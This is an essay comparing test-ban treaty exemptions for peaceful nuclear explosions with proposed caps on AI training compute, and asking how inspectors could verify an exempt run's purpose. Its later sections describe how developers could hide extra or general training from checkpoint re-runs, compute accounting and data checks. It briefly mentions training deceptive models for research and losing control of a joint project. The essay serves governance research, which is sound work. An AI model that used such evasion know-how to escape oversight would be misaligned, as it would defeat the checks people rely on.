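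The Soviet position on civil explosions shifted within a month. The head of the delegation, Morokhov, went back to Moscow for the weekend of 21 to 24 October. He returned with new positions but said he could not present them until Leonid Brezhnev had given a speech. On the morning of the speech, 2 November, the Soviet delegation offered a moratorium on civil explosions as a protocol to the treaty. Paul Warnke, the agency's director, gave this account to Carter in his *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*.

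This was a larger concession than any the Americans had to make on the subject, because it would have stopped projects that Soviet ministries were paying for. But a moratorium only suspends an activity, and the Soviet Union still refused an outright ban. According to Johnson, another suggestion at the talks was a moratorium lasting until civil explosions could be carried out without any military benefit. Russia revived this suggestion in 1996.

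The moratorium never took effect. The Soviet Union kept setting off civil nuclear explosions during the talks, including Kraton-3 in August 1978, which leaked radioactive material. The talks failed for other reasons. Under pressure from the military and the weapons laboratories, Carter cut the proposed length of the ban from five years to three and agreed to allow tests of up to 100 pounds of yield. Margaret Thatcher's government, elected in Britain in 1979, wanted a new missile system whose warheads might need testing. After Ronald Reagan's election in November 1980, the United States asked to suspend the talks, and they never resumed. It is therefore uncertain whether the United States and Britain would have settled for a moratorium.

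### China's case for an exemption

Negotiations on the CTBT opened in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Two years later the delegates were still working from a 97-page draft with more than 1,200 pairs of brackets around disputed words. Russia said early on that it wanted to keep the option of civil explosions, but its delegation made clear it would not hold up agreement over them. China was the only state that kept demanding an exemption.

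China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a disarmament treaty should not hinder the peaceful use of science. He also said that a populous developing country, short of energy and minerals per person, could not give up a potentially useful technology forever. A senior Chinese general conceded that the American and Soviet programmes had brought few if any economic benefits, but he did not think this justified banning the technology.

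In March 1995 the Chinese delegation also made a legal argument, invoking Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which the nuclear powers were to share any benefits of peaceful explosions with states that had no nuclear weapons. A complete ban would leave no benefits to share. Australia and 40 other NPT members responded with a text for that year's NPT review conference, stating that the benefits foreseen in Article V had not materialised and that no state had an active programme. A conference committee approved the text unanimously, despite China's earlier objections. But the conference failed to agree on a final declaration, so the text never gained full authority, and Sha could reply by quoting the 1985 declaration, which had endorsed Article V.

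The Chinese Foreign Ministry had other uses in mind, including making craters to store water or oil, protecting against changes in the climate, and destroying an asteroid on course for the Earth. *China's Big Bang Theory*, an April 1996 editorial in the Los Angeles Times, ridiculed the asteroid proposal, since astronomers knew of no asteroid likely to strike for a very long time. Even a real danger would not justify a standing exemption, because governments facing an asteroid could amend the treaty or withdraw from it under the clause on threats to their supreme interests.

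### Two attempts at a controlled exemption

China proposed that only the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT could carry out civil explosions, after a strict approval procedure and with international monitors present throughout. India then proposed adding any state that had already "conducted a peaceful nuclear explosion". India was the only state outside the five that fitted this description. Johnson thinks India did not expect to succeed and wanted to embarrass China. The amendment exposed a weakness in the Chinese plan, because China defended the exemption in the name of developing countries but reserved the explosions for the nuclear powers. Pakistan, usually close to China, opposed any exemption that might help India.

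In February 1996 Iran offered another version in a complete draft treaty. A state could ask to carry out a civil explosion in exceptional circumstances if it demonstrated a real benefit. Four-fifths of the treaty's members would have to agree, and inspectors would verify that the explosion was purely peaceful. Several delegations that had opposed exemptions showed interest. They assumed no request would ever win that many votes, so the clause seemed a small concession to bring China into the treaty.

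Johnson, who clearly sympathised with the campaigners, describes how they tried to change these delegations' minds. They argued that the clause could do harm even if no one ever set off an explosion. A state would have to support its request with technical information, which would give its laboratories a reason to keep designing nuclear explosives. Russia's idea of a moratorium until explosions could be free of military benefit would even have given designers a goal to work towards. Iran's draft also seemed to open civil explosions to every member, which contradicted the NPT. Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan and Mexico led the opposition, and by the end of March most delegations had turned against the clause.

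The campaigners were partly right, but design work would have been legal without an exemption. According to the American commentary at FAS, the CTBT does not prohibit designing and developing nuclear weapons, or even preparing to test them. Negotiators rejected a ban on preparations as unnecessary, hard to define and costly to verify. An exemption would therefore have given the laboratories no new legal right to do research, but it could have given them a respectable civil reason to ask their governments for money, and perhaps a reason to resist later limits on weapons research.

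### How China gave way

By March 1996 China had accepted most of the Australian proposal for the treaty's basic ban, which repeated the broad wording of 1963, but it still wanted civil explosions exempted. In private talks among the five nuclear powers, Sha offered to accept the Australian wording if a new Article II permitted civil explosions whenever the member states agreed by consensus. The offer leaked, and opponents mobilised against it. On 28 May Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the negotiations, published a draft treaty with no exemption.

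On 6 June Sha announced that China would accept a temporary ban. On 18 June his delegation proposed that every review conference automatically consider lifting it. Canada firmly opposed civil explosions, but it then worked with the Chinese on a version that moved the subject to the article on reviews and let a conference consider it only if a state raised it. Ramaker put this text into his second draft on 28 June. China carried out its last weapon test a month later (Poole, 1996, *China's last explosion ends nuclear tests*).

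Foreign diplomats disagreed about why China had held out so long. Many at first thought the demand was a bargaining chip. By late 1995, according to the Acronym Institute, some feared that China planned to delay the talks until Americans had elected a president who opposed the treaty. China's concession in June 1996 counts against the second theory, because it came five months before the American election and in time for the treaty to open for signature in September.

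CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, an account of Chinese decision-making published by a security centre at Stanford University, gives some support to the first theory. Its summary lists two issues on which China stood firm late in the talks: the danger that other states would abuse on-site inspections, and the requirement that every state able to test join before the treaty took effect. It does not list civil explosions. China probably cared less about them than about inspections, but after two years of public argument it needed to show that it had gained something by giving them up.

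### Articles I and VIII

Under Article I of the CTBT, each member undertakes not to carry out any nuclear explosion, and to prohibit and prevent explosions by anyone else in places under its control. It also promises not to cause, encourage or take part in a nuclear explosion anywhere. This promise rules out the explosion service that Article V of the NPT had foreseen.

Article VIII contains the compromise with China. It permits no explosions, but it sets out how the members could one day change Article I. *Article VIII*, another part of the American commentary, and Johnson describe the procedure:

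1. The members hold a review conference ten years after the treaty enters into force, unless a majority of them decides otherwise.
2. If any member asks, the conference must consider whether to permit underground explosions for peaceful purposes.
3. The conference decides by consensus, so a single objection ends the matter.
4. If nobody objects, the conference starts work on an amendment that "shall preclude any military benefits of such nuclear explosions".
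5. A member formally proposes the amendment, and a special conference considers it. Adoption again requires consensus.
6. The amendment takes effect only after the states that voted for it have ratified it.

This amendment needs consensus twice, rather than once like an ordinary amendment. The fourth step may be harder than either vote. According to the American commentary, the United States "does not know of, and does not foresee" any way to prevent military benefits from such explosions. If that is right, nobody could write an amendment that met the treaty's condition. The treaty also cannot enter into force until the United States, China, India, Pakistan and the other listed states have ratified it, so any of them could block an amendment.

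The compromise worked because each side could describe it in its own way. China could tell its public that peaceful explosions might still be allowed later, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentions the review procedure in its short summary of the treaty. The other states could point to Article I, which has no exception. Harriman had received a similar consolation in 1963, when Gromyko agreed that a future amendment might allow civil explosions, but no such amendment followed.

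The treaty is still not in force, so the ten-year period before its first review conference has not begun. Even if all the missing ratifications arrived in 2027, the first conference would normally meet in 2037.

### Why the ban had no exception

The poor record of civil explosions made the ban much easier to accept. In 1963 the United States had ambitious plans for them and asked for an exemption. In 1977 the Soviet Union had a working programme and would agree only to suspend it. By 1996 no government had a programme to close, and China was defending a use it might want someday. But the poor record cannot fully explain the ban. Governments do not usually forbid a technology by treaty merely because it is uneconomic, and they could have let anyone who wanted an uneconomic canal pay for it.

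The negotiators had reason to forbid peaceful nuclear explosions because any such explosion might bring a weapons benefit. The inspectors in Iran's draft or the monitors China proposed might sometimes have confirmed that a project was purely civil, but this would not have removed that benefit.

A total ban also made the treaty easier to enforce. Any nuclear explosion that a monitoring station detects is a violation, so governments need not argue about its purpose. An exemption would have required members to decide who could use it, and India's amendment had shown how quickly that question would divide them.

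The nuclear powers wanted a simple ban, but they rejected Indonesia's proposal to ban all nuclear weapon testing, including tests without an explosion. The United States planned to continue computer modelling, laser fusion and subcritical experiments, which use small amounts of nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. FAS confirms that the treaty permits all three. Weapons laboratories could therefore continue much of their research under the ban, but these methods were of no use to civil engineers who wanted to dig harbours or open storage cavities with nuclear explosions.

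## Which AI training runs would be exempt from a cap

Governments had more than thirty years of experience with civil nuclear explosions when they banned all nuclear explosions in 1996, but people drafting caps on AI training have no comparable experience to draw on. They disagree about exemptions. Four proposals from 2025 would ban training runs above a stated number of FLOP. One has a clause for exempting particular fields, and the others rely on licences, a single international developer, or a limit so high that few projects would reach it.

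### Four proposed caps

The lowest cap comes from a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A technical body could authorise larger runs for activities it considers safe, but the United States and China could each veto its decision.

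*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs. It mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as a threshold for closer regulatory scrutiny, but *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists it as the level above which the plan bans training. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the stricter reading is probably the intended one.

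With the pause button, each AI chip would stop after a licensed number of operations, and its owner would have to ask a regulator or treaty body for more. The authority would consider the current risk and the owner's legal status and compliance with safety rules. A cancer institute might get enough renewals to pass 10²⁵ operations, but it would get them as an approved user rather than for its work on cancer.

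*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes capping the total computation behind a model's output at 10²⁷ FLOP. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants the cap to be as unambiguous as possible, and his key provisions exempt no particular field. He would treat narrow, weak or passive systems more leniently, at first in liability law and later through lighter regulation. A developer who showed that a system was narrow could escape strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even when they are not at fault, but would still have to stay within the cap.

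*A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would also ban training above 10²⁷ and require a licence above 10²⁵, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Aguirre, who endorses the plan, says it would send all frontier AI development through a single international entity. If that entity is allowed to train above 10²⁷, the plan exempts one developer from the ban.

| Proposal | Ban above | Licence or monitoring above | Way past the ban |
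|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² | Carve-outs for activities that a technical body considers safe |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | No separate figure | Renewed licences for approved users |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Possibly the single international entity |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | None by field |

### The exemption clause in the lowest cap

Scher and colleagues divide training runs into three bands. Developers may do runs below 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, they must report the run in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs above 10²⁴ are illegal. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. About 400 of them could reach the upper limit in a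 month.

Article IV(4) lets the Coalition Technical Body, which would run the agreement from day to day, authorise carve-outs for "safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology", and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. A carve-out may exempt runs above 10²⁴ from the cap, under the body's oversight. It may also make approval the default for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, which only makes a licence easier to get. The clause sets no test of what is safe and no maximum size for an exempt run, and it does not specify whether the body would approve runs one by one or whole fields at once.

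The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, which oversees the technical body. The Council makes its own decisions by consensus, but a carve-out stands unless a member objects. This is much easier than getting a civil explosion permitted under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, whose members would have to agree by consensus twice. It also leaves most countries without a say. A French hospital group would get its carve-out only if neither the United States nor China objected, and either government might object simply because the other's companies stood to gain.

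Under Article II, if a developer exceeds the limits without explicit authorisation, the parties must presume that it aims to create superintelligence. This would apply to a hospital group that used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model to read medical scans, even if everyone believed that was its purpose. Inspectors therefore do not have to argue about motive. The 1976 treaty avoided similar arguments by making a 300-kiloton explosion illegal whatever its purpose.

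An exemption makes that argument relevant again. If a company has permission to train a driving model but trains a general one instead, that run is unauthorised and the presumption should apply. But someone must first notice that the run was not the one the company described.

Scher and colleagues do not explain how anyone would notice misuse of the carve-outs. Their notes on Article IV defend the thresholds and discuss access to training data, but not the carve-outs. Article VII, on verifying how chips are used, lists inspectors, cameras, power measurements and the rerunning of declared computations. These measures are meant to keep chips from being used for prohibited training, and the article has no separate check for runs that a carve-out permits.

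Some of the tools in Article VII would work less well at an exempt site. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could prevent training by allowing only slow connections. An exempt run would need fast connections, which the developer could also use for a forbidden run.

The rules for the middle band would help if the technical body applied them to exempt runs. Developers in that band must submit all their training code, give supervised access to their data, and use only techniques on an approved list. The list applies to every run above 10²², so on a plain reading it would also bind exempt runs. A hospital could then train a larger model than other developers but could not try a new training method on it.

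The clause also omits the separate limit of 10²³ FLOP that Scher and colleagues put on further training of existing models. Many requests might involve such training, because a hospital, for example, would often find it cheaper to adapt an existing general model than to train one from scratch. Article IV(4) mentions only runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. A medical adaptation of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would therefore be illegal under the article's first paragraph, yet seem eligible for default approval under the fourth. A final text would have to settle which paragraph prevails.

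Article VIII permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, but it exempts them only from the agreement's restrictions on research. A drug-discovery team could freely develop methods for its own field but would still need a carve-out to train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

### How the height of the cap decides who needs an exemption

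Many scientific models are far too small for any of these caps to affect them. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth as much compute as GPT-4. He writes that 10²⁷ FLOP is more than anyone had used to train an AI system, so AlphaFold's total must be below 10²² FLOP. Even the strictest of the four plans would have allowed AlphaFold's training without monitoring.

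Weather models can be small too. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, which forecasts the weather up to ten days ahead, for about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips. Those chips could have performed at most about 2 × 10²² operations in that time.

Two biology models are much larger. EvolutionaryScale reported 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the largest version of its protein model, ESM3. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute and its partners, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each letter, or about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Makers of self-driving cars publish too little about their training runs to show whether they would need the exemption that Scher and colleagues have in mind for them.

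The table sets these models beside three general ones, whose figures come from Scher and colleagues.

| Model | Use | Training FLOP | Caps it would exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Protein shapes | Below 10²² | None |
| GraphCast | Weather | At most about 2 × 10²² | None |
| ESM3 (largest version) | Protein design | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Evo 2 (larger version) | DNA | About 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
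| DeepSeek-V3 | General | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | About 4 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| gpt-oss-120B | General | About 5 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |

Under a cap of 10²⁴ floating-point operations, EvolutionaryScale could have complied by using about 7 per cent less compute to train ESM3, probably with little effect on the model. Evo 2's developers would have had to cut their training compute by more than half or ask for an exemption.

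A cap of 10²⁵ would allow both biology models without anyone having to judge what they were for, but it would also allow every general model in the table. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ as of mid-2025. They chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous and because they wanted to leave a margin for better algorithms. Exemptions would let them keep the low limit without blocking biology models, but someone would have to decide which large runs were really for biology.

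At 10²⁷ the problem hardly arises yet, but regulators may lower the limit, and a plan that needs no exemptions in its first year may then need some. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, regulators would have to lower a cap from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ in a little over six years to hold the permitted level of ability constant, or from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ in about two. Scientific models may also come to need less compute, so a falling cap would not necessarily cover them.

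### What an exemption can depend on

If the exemption depends on the field of use, a model trained only on scans to detect tumours would clearly qualify. An assistant that answers doctors' questions is harder to classify, because its developer would probably begin by training it on general text. Aguirre expects developers with a fixed compute budget to use perhaps half of it for general training and the rest for a narrower range of tasks. If the medical assistant were trained this way, half of its run would be the kind of training that the cap forbids.

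Driving raises a similar difficulty. Aguirre points out that a self-driving car needs extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough for the road, even though driving looks like a narrow task. A car company could therefore train a very broad model and truthfully say it was for driving.

The exemption could instead depend on how many kinds of task the model can do. A weather model that produces only wind, temperature and pressure is clearly narrow. A chemistry model that reads papers, plans experiments and writes code to analyse the results is harder to classify, because it serves one science but its planning and programming skills would be useful almost anywhere.

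It is also difficult to judge how broad a model will be before it is trained. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they cap compute because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training. An exemption for narrow models requires that same prediction. Officials can sometimes make it from the training data, since a model trained only on weather records is unlikely to learn to write software, but with mixed data they would have to guess.

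A cap could also exempt certain types of developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers, rather than particular models or their uses. They were not writing about a cap, but one based on the same principle would exempt universities and small firms. A public university that trains a protein model on a government computer and publishes the results would clearly qualify. It is harder to decide whether to exempt the university if an AI company lends it the chips and the engineers, who then take what they have learned back to the company.

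A developer's size is also a poor guide to what it can train. About 400 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. At the 2025 price they would have cost about $12 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

Scher and colleagues do not exempt military laboratories from the cap, but would consider giving foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites. Military laboratories are a hard case because a government that wanted to exceed the cap would have an obvious reason to do it there.

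Safety research often needs no exemption, because testing a finished model usually involves no training. Some tests do require it, and there is a clear case for exempting evaluators who train a model further to see whether it has dangerous abilities that it does not normally display. The case is less clear for researchers who want to train a deceptive model to learn how to detect one, since Aguirre suggests forbidding deliberately deceptive systems altogether.

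The hardest exemption request to decide would be one for training a very capable model. Scher and colleagues expect the toughest problems of keeping AI under control to appear only at advanced levels of ability. A safety researcher could therefore reasonably conclude that small models are not enough, and ask to build the kind of system the cap exists to prevent. The negotiators of the 1976 treaty dealt with a similar problem by requiring all development tests of peaceful explosives to take place at the weapon test sites. Governments would have to create an equivalent site for AI training to use the same approach.

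A clear candidate for an exemption is a single joint international project that trains one model at a site all the members can monitor, while everyone else stays under the cap. Any other run above the cap would then be illegal, so inspectors would not have to determine its purpose. But the members would probably lend engineers to the project and expect them back with whatever they had learned, and they might demand copies of the model's parameters.

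Even if nobody cheated, the governments running a joint project could still lose control of what they built. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored project only as one possible condition for eventually lifting the restrictions, after years of success in safety research. *A Narrow Path*, as Aguirre describes it, makes the joint entity part of the plan.

### Biology models that are both science and a hazard

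A narrow model can still be dangerous. One that can help design a vaccine might also help someone make a virus more harmful. The developers of Evo 2 tried to reduce this danger by training it without data on viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. But they also released the model's parameters, so others can train it further on the missing data. Aguirre advises regulators to assume that people will remove any safeguard they can from widely available models.

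He would put an expert virology model in a stricter tier of regulation even if it was narrow and passive. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, took a similar approach. It required developers to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but set the threshold at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Biology models therefore had to be reported at a thousandth of the compute, whereas exempting them from a cap would allow them more compute than models in other fields.

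The strength of this objection to a biology exemption depends on the aim of the cap. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, and a virus model probably does little to bring that closer, so exempting it would not strictly be a loophole in their agreement. But they also list new biological weapons among the dangers of advanced AI. If the Director-General considered only whether a run would advance general intelligence, the technical body could exempt a model that helped someone build such a weapon.

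### Distinctions in existing law and company practice

The EU's AI Act excludes AI models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The word "sole" makes this fairly strict, since a university model that a company also sold would not qualify. A training cap could use the same wording, but it would be harder to apply, because an authority would have to decide before training, when it had only the developer's plan, whereas under the Act it can look at how people use the finished model.

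The Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. That exclusion is reasonable in a law that mainly regulates products, but it would defeat a training cap, because developers train models before they sell them.

The Act also excludes military AI, and Aguirre counts this among its weaknesses. A cap with the same exclusion would let governments train models that no one else was allowed to train.

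Two AI companies each paused part of their training in 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) aimed at deployment. It also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Both companies chose what to stop by method and risk rather than by field. These accounts come from the companies themselves, so they are weak evidence that outsiders could enforce such a distinction.

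### Whether exemptions would be worth having

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up some beneficial AI. If a cap stopped a large biology model that would have led to a new drug a few years sooner, people would die because of the delay. Exemptions could prevent some of that loss and make a cap easier to accept. Scher and colleagues would attract reluctant countries partly by offering them AI infrastructure for permitted uses, which would be more attractive if those uses included medicine and driving. LawAI, a legal research institute, told a Californian working group that compute thresholds work best when combined with other tools, including carve-outs and exemptions.

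The test-ban talks give only a little support to the argument that exemptions make a treaty easier to accept. Averell Harriman warned in 1963 that a treaty without an exemption for peaceful explosions would be harder to get through the Senate, but the Senate approved it without one. China insisted on an exemption for two years, then accepted a review clause instead.

Aguirre thinks the world would lose "surprisingly little" by staying under his cap. He accepts that delaying some cures would be a real loss, but points out that many of the best scientific systems are narrow and need little compute. This argument is convincing for a cap of 10²⁷ but less convincing for one of 10²⁴, which Evo 2 would have exceeded.

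The main objection to exemptions is that even a developer that keeps to the approved purpose gains experience and parameters it can use for other work. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a developer may do any training below 10²² FLOP without oversight, including further training of an existing model. A company could get permission to train a medical model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then use another 10²¹ FLOP to adapt it to different work without telling anyone, unless the technical body had forbidden this as a condition of the exemption.

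How much the company could gain depends on what the model can already do. A model that reads scans would be of little use for anything else, but a medical assistant trained on general text might need only a little more training to do other work. Aguirre's counting method would expose the second step. It adds up the compute of every model that contributed to an output, so the adapted model's total would include the full 5 × 10²⁴ and exceed a cap of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues could adopt this rule without changing their limits.

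Exemptions would also encourage companies to relabel their models. If driving models could exceed the cap and general ones could not, a company that wanted to train a general model would have good reason to buy a car maker and call the model a driving model. Drafters could avoid most of this by exempting only models trained solely on scans, proteins, DNA or weather records. That exemption would do little for the companies that most want to train above the cap. Few scientists would need it either, since only two of the four scientific models in the table, ESM3 and Evo 2, exceed even the lowest limit.

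## Whether inspectors could verify the purpose of a training run

Inspectors enforcing a flat training cap only have to show that no run exceeded it, whatever the model was for. If the cap exempts protein models, some larger runs become legal, and inspectors also have to show what those runs trained.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, compares how much inspectors would need to know under different rules. They could check a limit on how many chips a company may own without knowing what the chips do, but they would need more information to check a ban on certain kinds of AI development. They would first work out how much of the company's computation went into developing AI of any kind, for example with the help of cloud providers that classify their customers' work, and then examine only that part.

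Under a flat cap, inspectors can sometimes verify compliance from a data centre's total training compute alone. If a data centre used 8 × 10²³ FLOP for training in a year, no run that it carried out on its own that year can have exceeded a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. An exempt run exceeds the cap openly, so the total doesn't help inspectors decide whether it was legal. They have to establish that the developer ran the computation it declared, and that this computation qualifies for the exemption. A developer could declare its run truthfully and still not qualify, for instance because it used data that the exemption doesn't cover.

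### A protein model of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose a company declares a protein model of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and has an exemption to exceed the cap. An H100 chip can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second in the number format that their draft uses for counting, but in practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,000 chips would need about 88 days. Training takes six operations per parameter for each letter of protein sequence, so the model might have 100 billion parameters and learn from 5 trillion letters.

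A language model with as many parameters, trained on 5 trillion fragments of text, would take about the same number of operations and could occupy the same chips for the same 88 days. Koopmanschap and Barten use a figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 chips, which means the cluster would draw about a megawatt in either case.

Inspectors therefore can't determine what the company trained from chip counts and power meters. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that inspectors would struggle even to classify a chip's activity from its power consumption if a government were trying to mislead them. Telling one training run from another would presumably be harder, because both consist mostly of the same kind of arithmetic.

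Counting still helps inspectors check that a declared run explains all the work the chips did, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. Over 88 days, 1,000 chips provide about 2.1 million chip-hours. Inspectors divide the declared operations by the number a chip could realistically perform in an hour, and compare the result with that total.

The weak point is the chips' efficiency, or utilisation, which Baker and colleagues report can range from below 1 per cent to about 90. They advise inspectors to assume a high figure to avoid excusing missing time. If inspectors assumed 50 per cent for the protein run, it would account for only 1.7 million chip-hours. In the remaining 400,000 or so, the cluster could have performed another 7.5 × 10²³ operations, which is below the cap but 75 times the level at which the draft agreement requires approval. The count alone couldn't show whether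 the company had performed these extra operations or had run its chips less efficiently than inspectors assumed.

Most of the methods in the RAND paper are also meant for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. The protein run is at or below the bottom of that range, where measurement errors matter more.

### Reading the code and data

The company would have to submit its code, open its data to inspectors, and agree in advance on the small changes its engineers could make during training. The technical body could refuse permission if the company gave inspectors too little access to the data.

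Nobody can read 5 trillion letters, so inspectors would have to rely on software. Baker and colleagues describe several checks. A program can count how often each symbol appears and compare the counts with those typical of the declared kind of data. Inspectors can choose random samples and ask the company to trace them to a public database or another source. They can also test how well an existing model trained on a known kind of data predicts the new data.

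These tests suit proteins fairly well. Protein sequences use an alphabet of about 20 letters, in proportions that biologists know, so a large quantity of ordinary text would stand out. An existing protein model should predict the company's sequences about as well as it predicts other protein sequences. Tracing would work less well for sequences the company measured in its own laboratory or generated with another model. Statistical tests can also miss deliberately disguised data, and Baker and colleagues mention disguised biological sequences as a concern.

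Inspectors would check the code to confirm that the program learns from the declared data. They could require the company to write the program in three separate parts: one to make predictions and score them, one to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, and one to update the parameters. They could then replace the second part with their own version and check whether the results agreed.

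If both reviews succeeded, inspectors would know that the company had prepared a protein run, but not yet whether it had carried one out.

### A list of approved techniques

Inspectors would compare the submitted code with the draft agreement's list of approved techniques, which would cover the model's architecture, the rule for updating parameters, the method of dividing work among chips, and similar choices.

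Checking a training run against a list of permitted methods could show that the company wasn't using a protein project to test a new training method. It would show much less about what the model was for, because biology and language models often use the same methods. Many protein and DNA models, like language models, learn by predicting the next symbol in a sequence. A list strict enough to exclude language models would probably exclude many biology models too.

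### Inspectors on site

The American and Chinese inspectors at the site could count the chips, examine the cables, install cameras and make sure that nobody connected the cluster to other machines. Governments have long used similar arrangements. Scher and colleagues note that the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites.

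An inspector in a data centre can see the cabinets and cables but not the computation. Observers under the 1976 treaty were similarly limited, since they could watch a crew lower an explosive but not look inside its canister. Inspectors could install devices that copy some of the data passing between chips. According to Baker and colleagues, each device could handle enough data to fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so inspectors would have to keep only samples or analyse the data as it passed. Researchers also don't yet know how to use such data to confirm that a cluster ran only the declared program.

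Inspectors may learn the purpose of a training run more easily from people than from cables. The draft agreement provides for American and Chinese auditors inside organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from forbidden research. Over 88 days, an auditor would see whether the engineers spent their time on proteins, which test results worried them and which customers visited. Inspectors could also interview staff, and employees could report violations in confidence. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but the success of these programmes depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. A project with 1,000 chips might need only a small team, so this check would probably be weaker there than at a large AI company.

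### Re-running part of the computation

Inspectors can also repeat part of a training run, which they could never do with a nuclear explosion. The company saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, start from the earlier checkpoint, run the declared code on the declared data and check whether the result matches the later checkpoint.

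If the company divided the protein run into 1,000 equal intervals, each would take 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Repeating ten of them would take 1 per cent of the original computation, or about nine days on 100 chips.

The number of intervals inspectors need to repeat depends on the size of the violation they are looking for. A hidden language run would have to take up at least a third of the computation to exceed the 10²⁴ cap by itself. If a third of the intervals were false, and repeating a false interval always exposed it, inspectors who repeated ten intervals at random would miss all the false ones less than 2 per cent of the time. But a hidden run of 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft agreement requires approval, would occupy only three or four intervals. Inspectors would have to repeat more than half the run to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one of them.

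Inspectors could therefore establish, at a modest cost, that the run was mostly about proteins, but not that it was entirely about proteins. An exemption that forbade all general training data would be far harder to enforce than one that allowed a small share. Baker and colleagues similarly say that their methods could verify a rule covering 90 per cent of a model's data, but not necessarily one covering all of it.

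These calculations assume that inspectors can recognise a false interval, which is less certain because a dishonest developer might construct records that appear to match. Baker and colleagues suggest several safeguards, such as requiring the company to start from random parameters and train on its data in a random order that it did not choose. Inspectors could also check whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it was supposedly just trained on. Experiments published in 2023 give these safeguards some support, but Baker and colleagues call the testing limited and accept that new forms of deception may appear.

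Even a run that the developer reported honestly may also fail to repeat exactly, because many chips add numbers in a slightly different order each time, which changes the rounding. This seems manageable, since the random differences in some training experiments were small compared with the signs of a violation, and Google DeepMind trained the first Gemini model on equipment that gave exactly repeatable results.

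A protein model that learns from a fixed database is easier to verify than many general models. Developers often improve general models by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates new data as it trains. They can't put this data in a random order beforehand, so inspectors lose one of their main safeguards.

### Testing the model

The draft agreement lets the technical body ask for checkpoints and the final model. Inspectors could look for abilities that a protein model shouldn't have, such as writing software or answering questions in English. If the model's input and output consisted only of amino-acid letters, inspectors would have some reassurance but couldn't test the model with ordinary questions.

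Inspectors could also check whether the model performed its declared task as well as the declared amount of computation would suggest. Larger training runs usually produce better predictions, and the improvement follows a fairly regular curve. A model trained on proteins with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP should predict unfamiliar sequences better than one trained with a tenth of that. If the declared model did no better, inspectors would have reason to ask what the rest of the computation was used for. Baker and colleagues caution that these curves are imprecise and may hold only under limited conditions, so a poor result might come from an unsuccessful project rather than a dishonest one.

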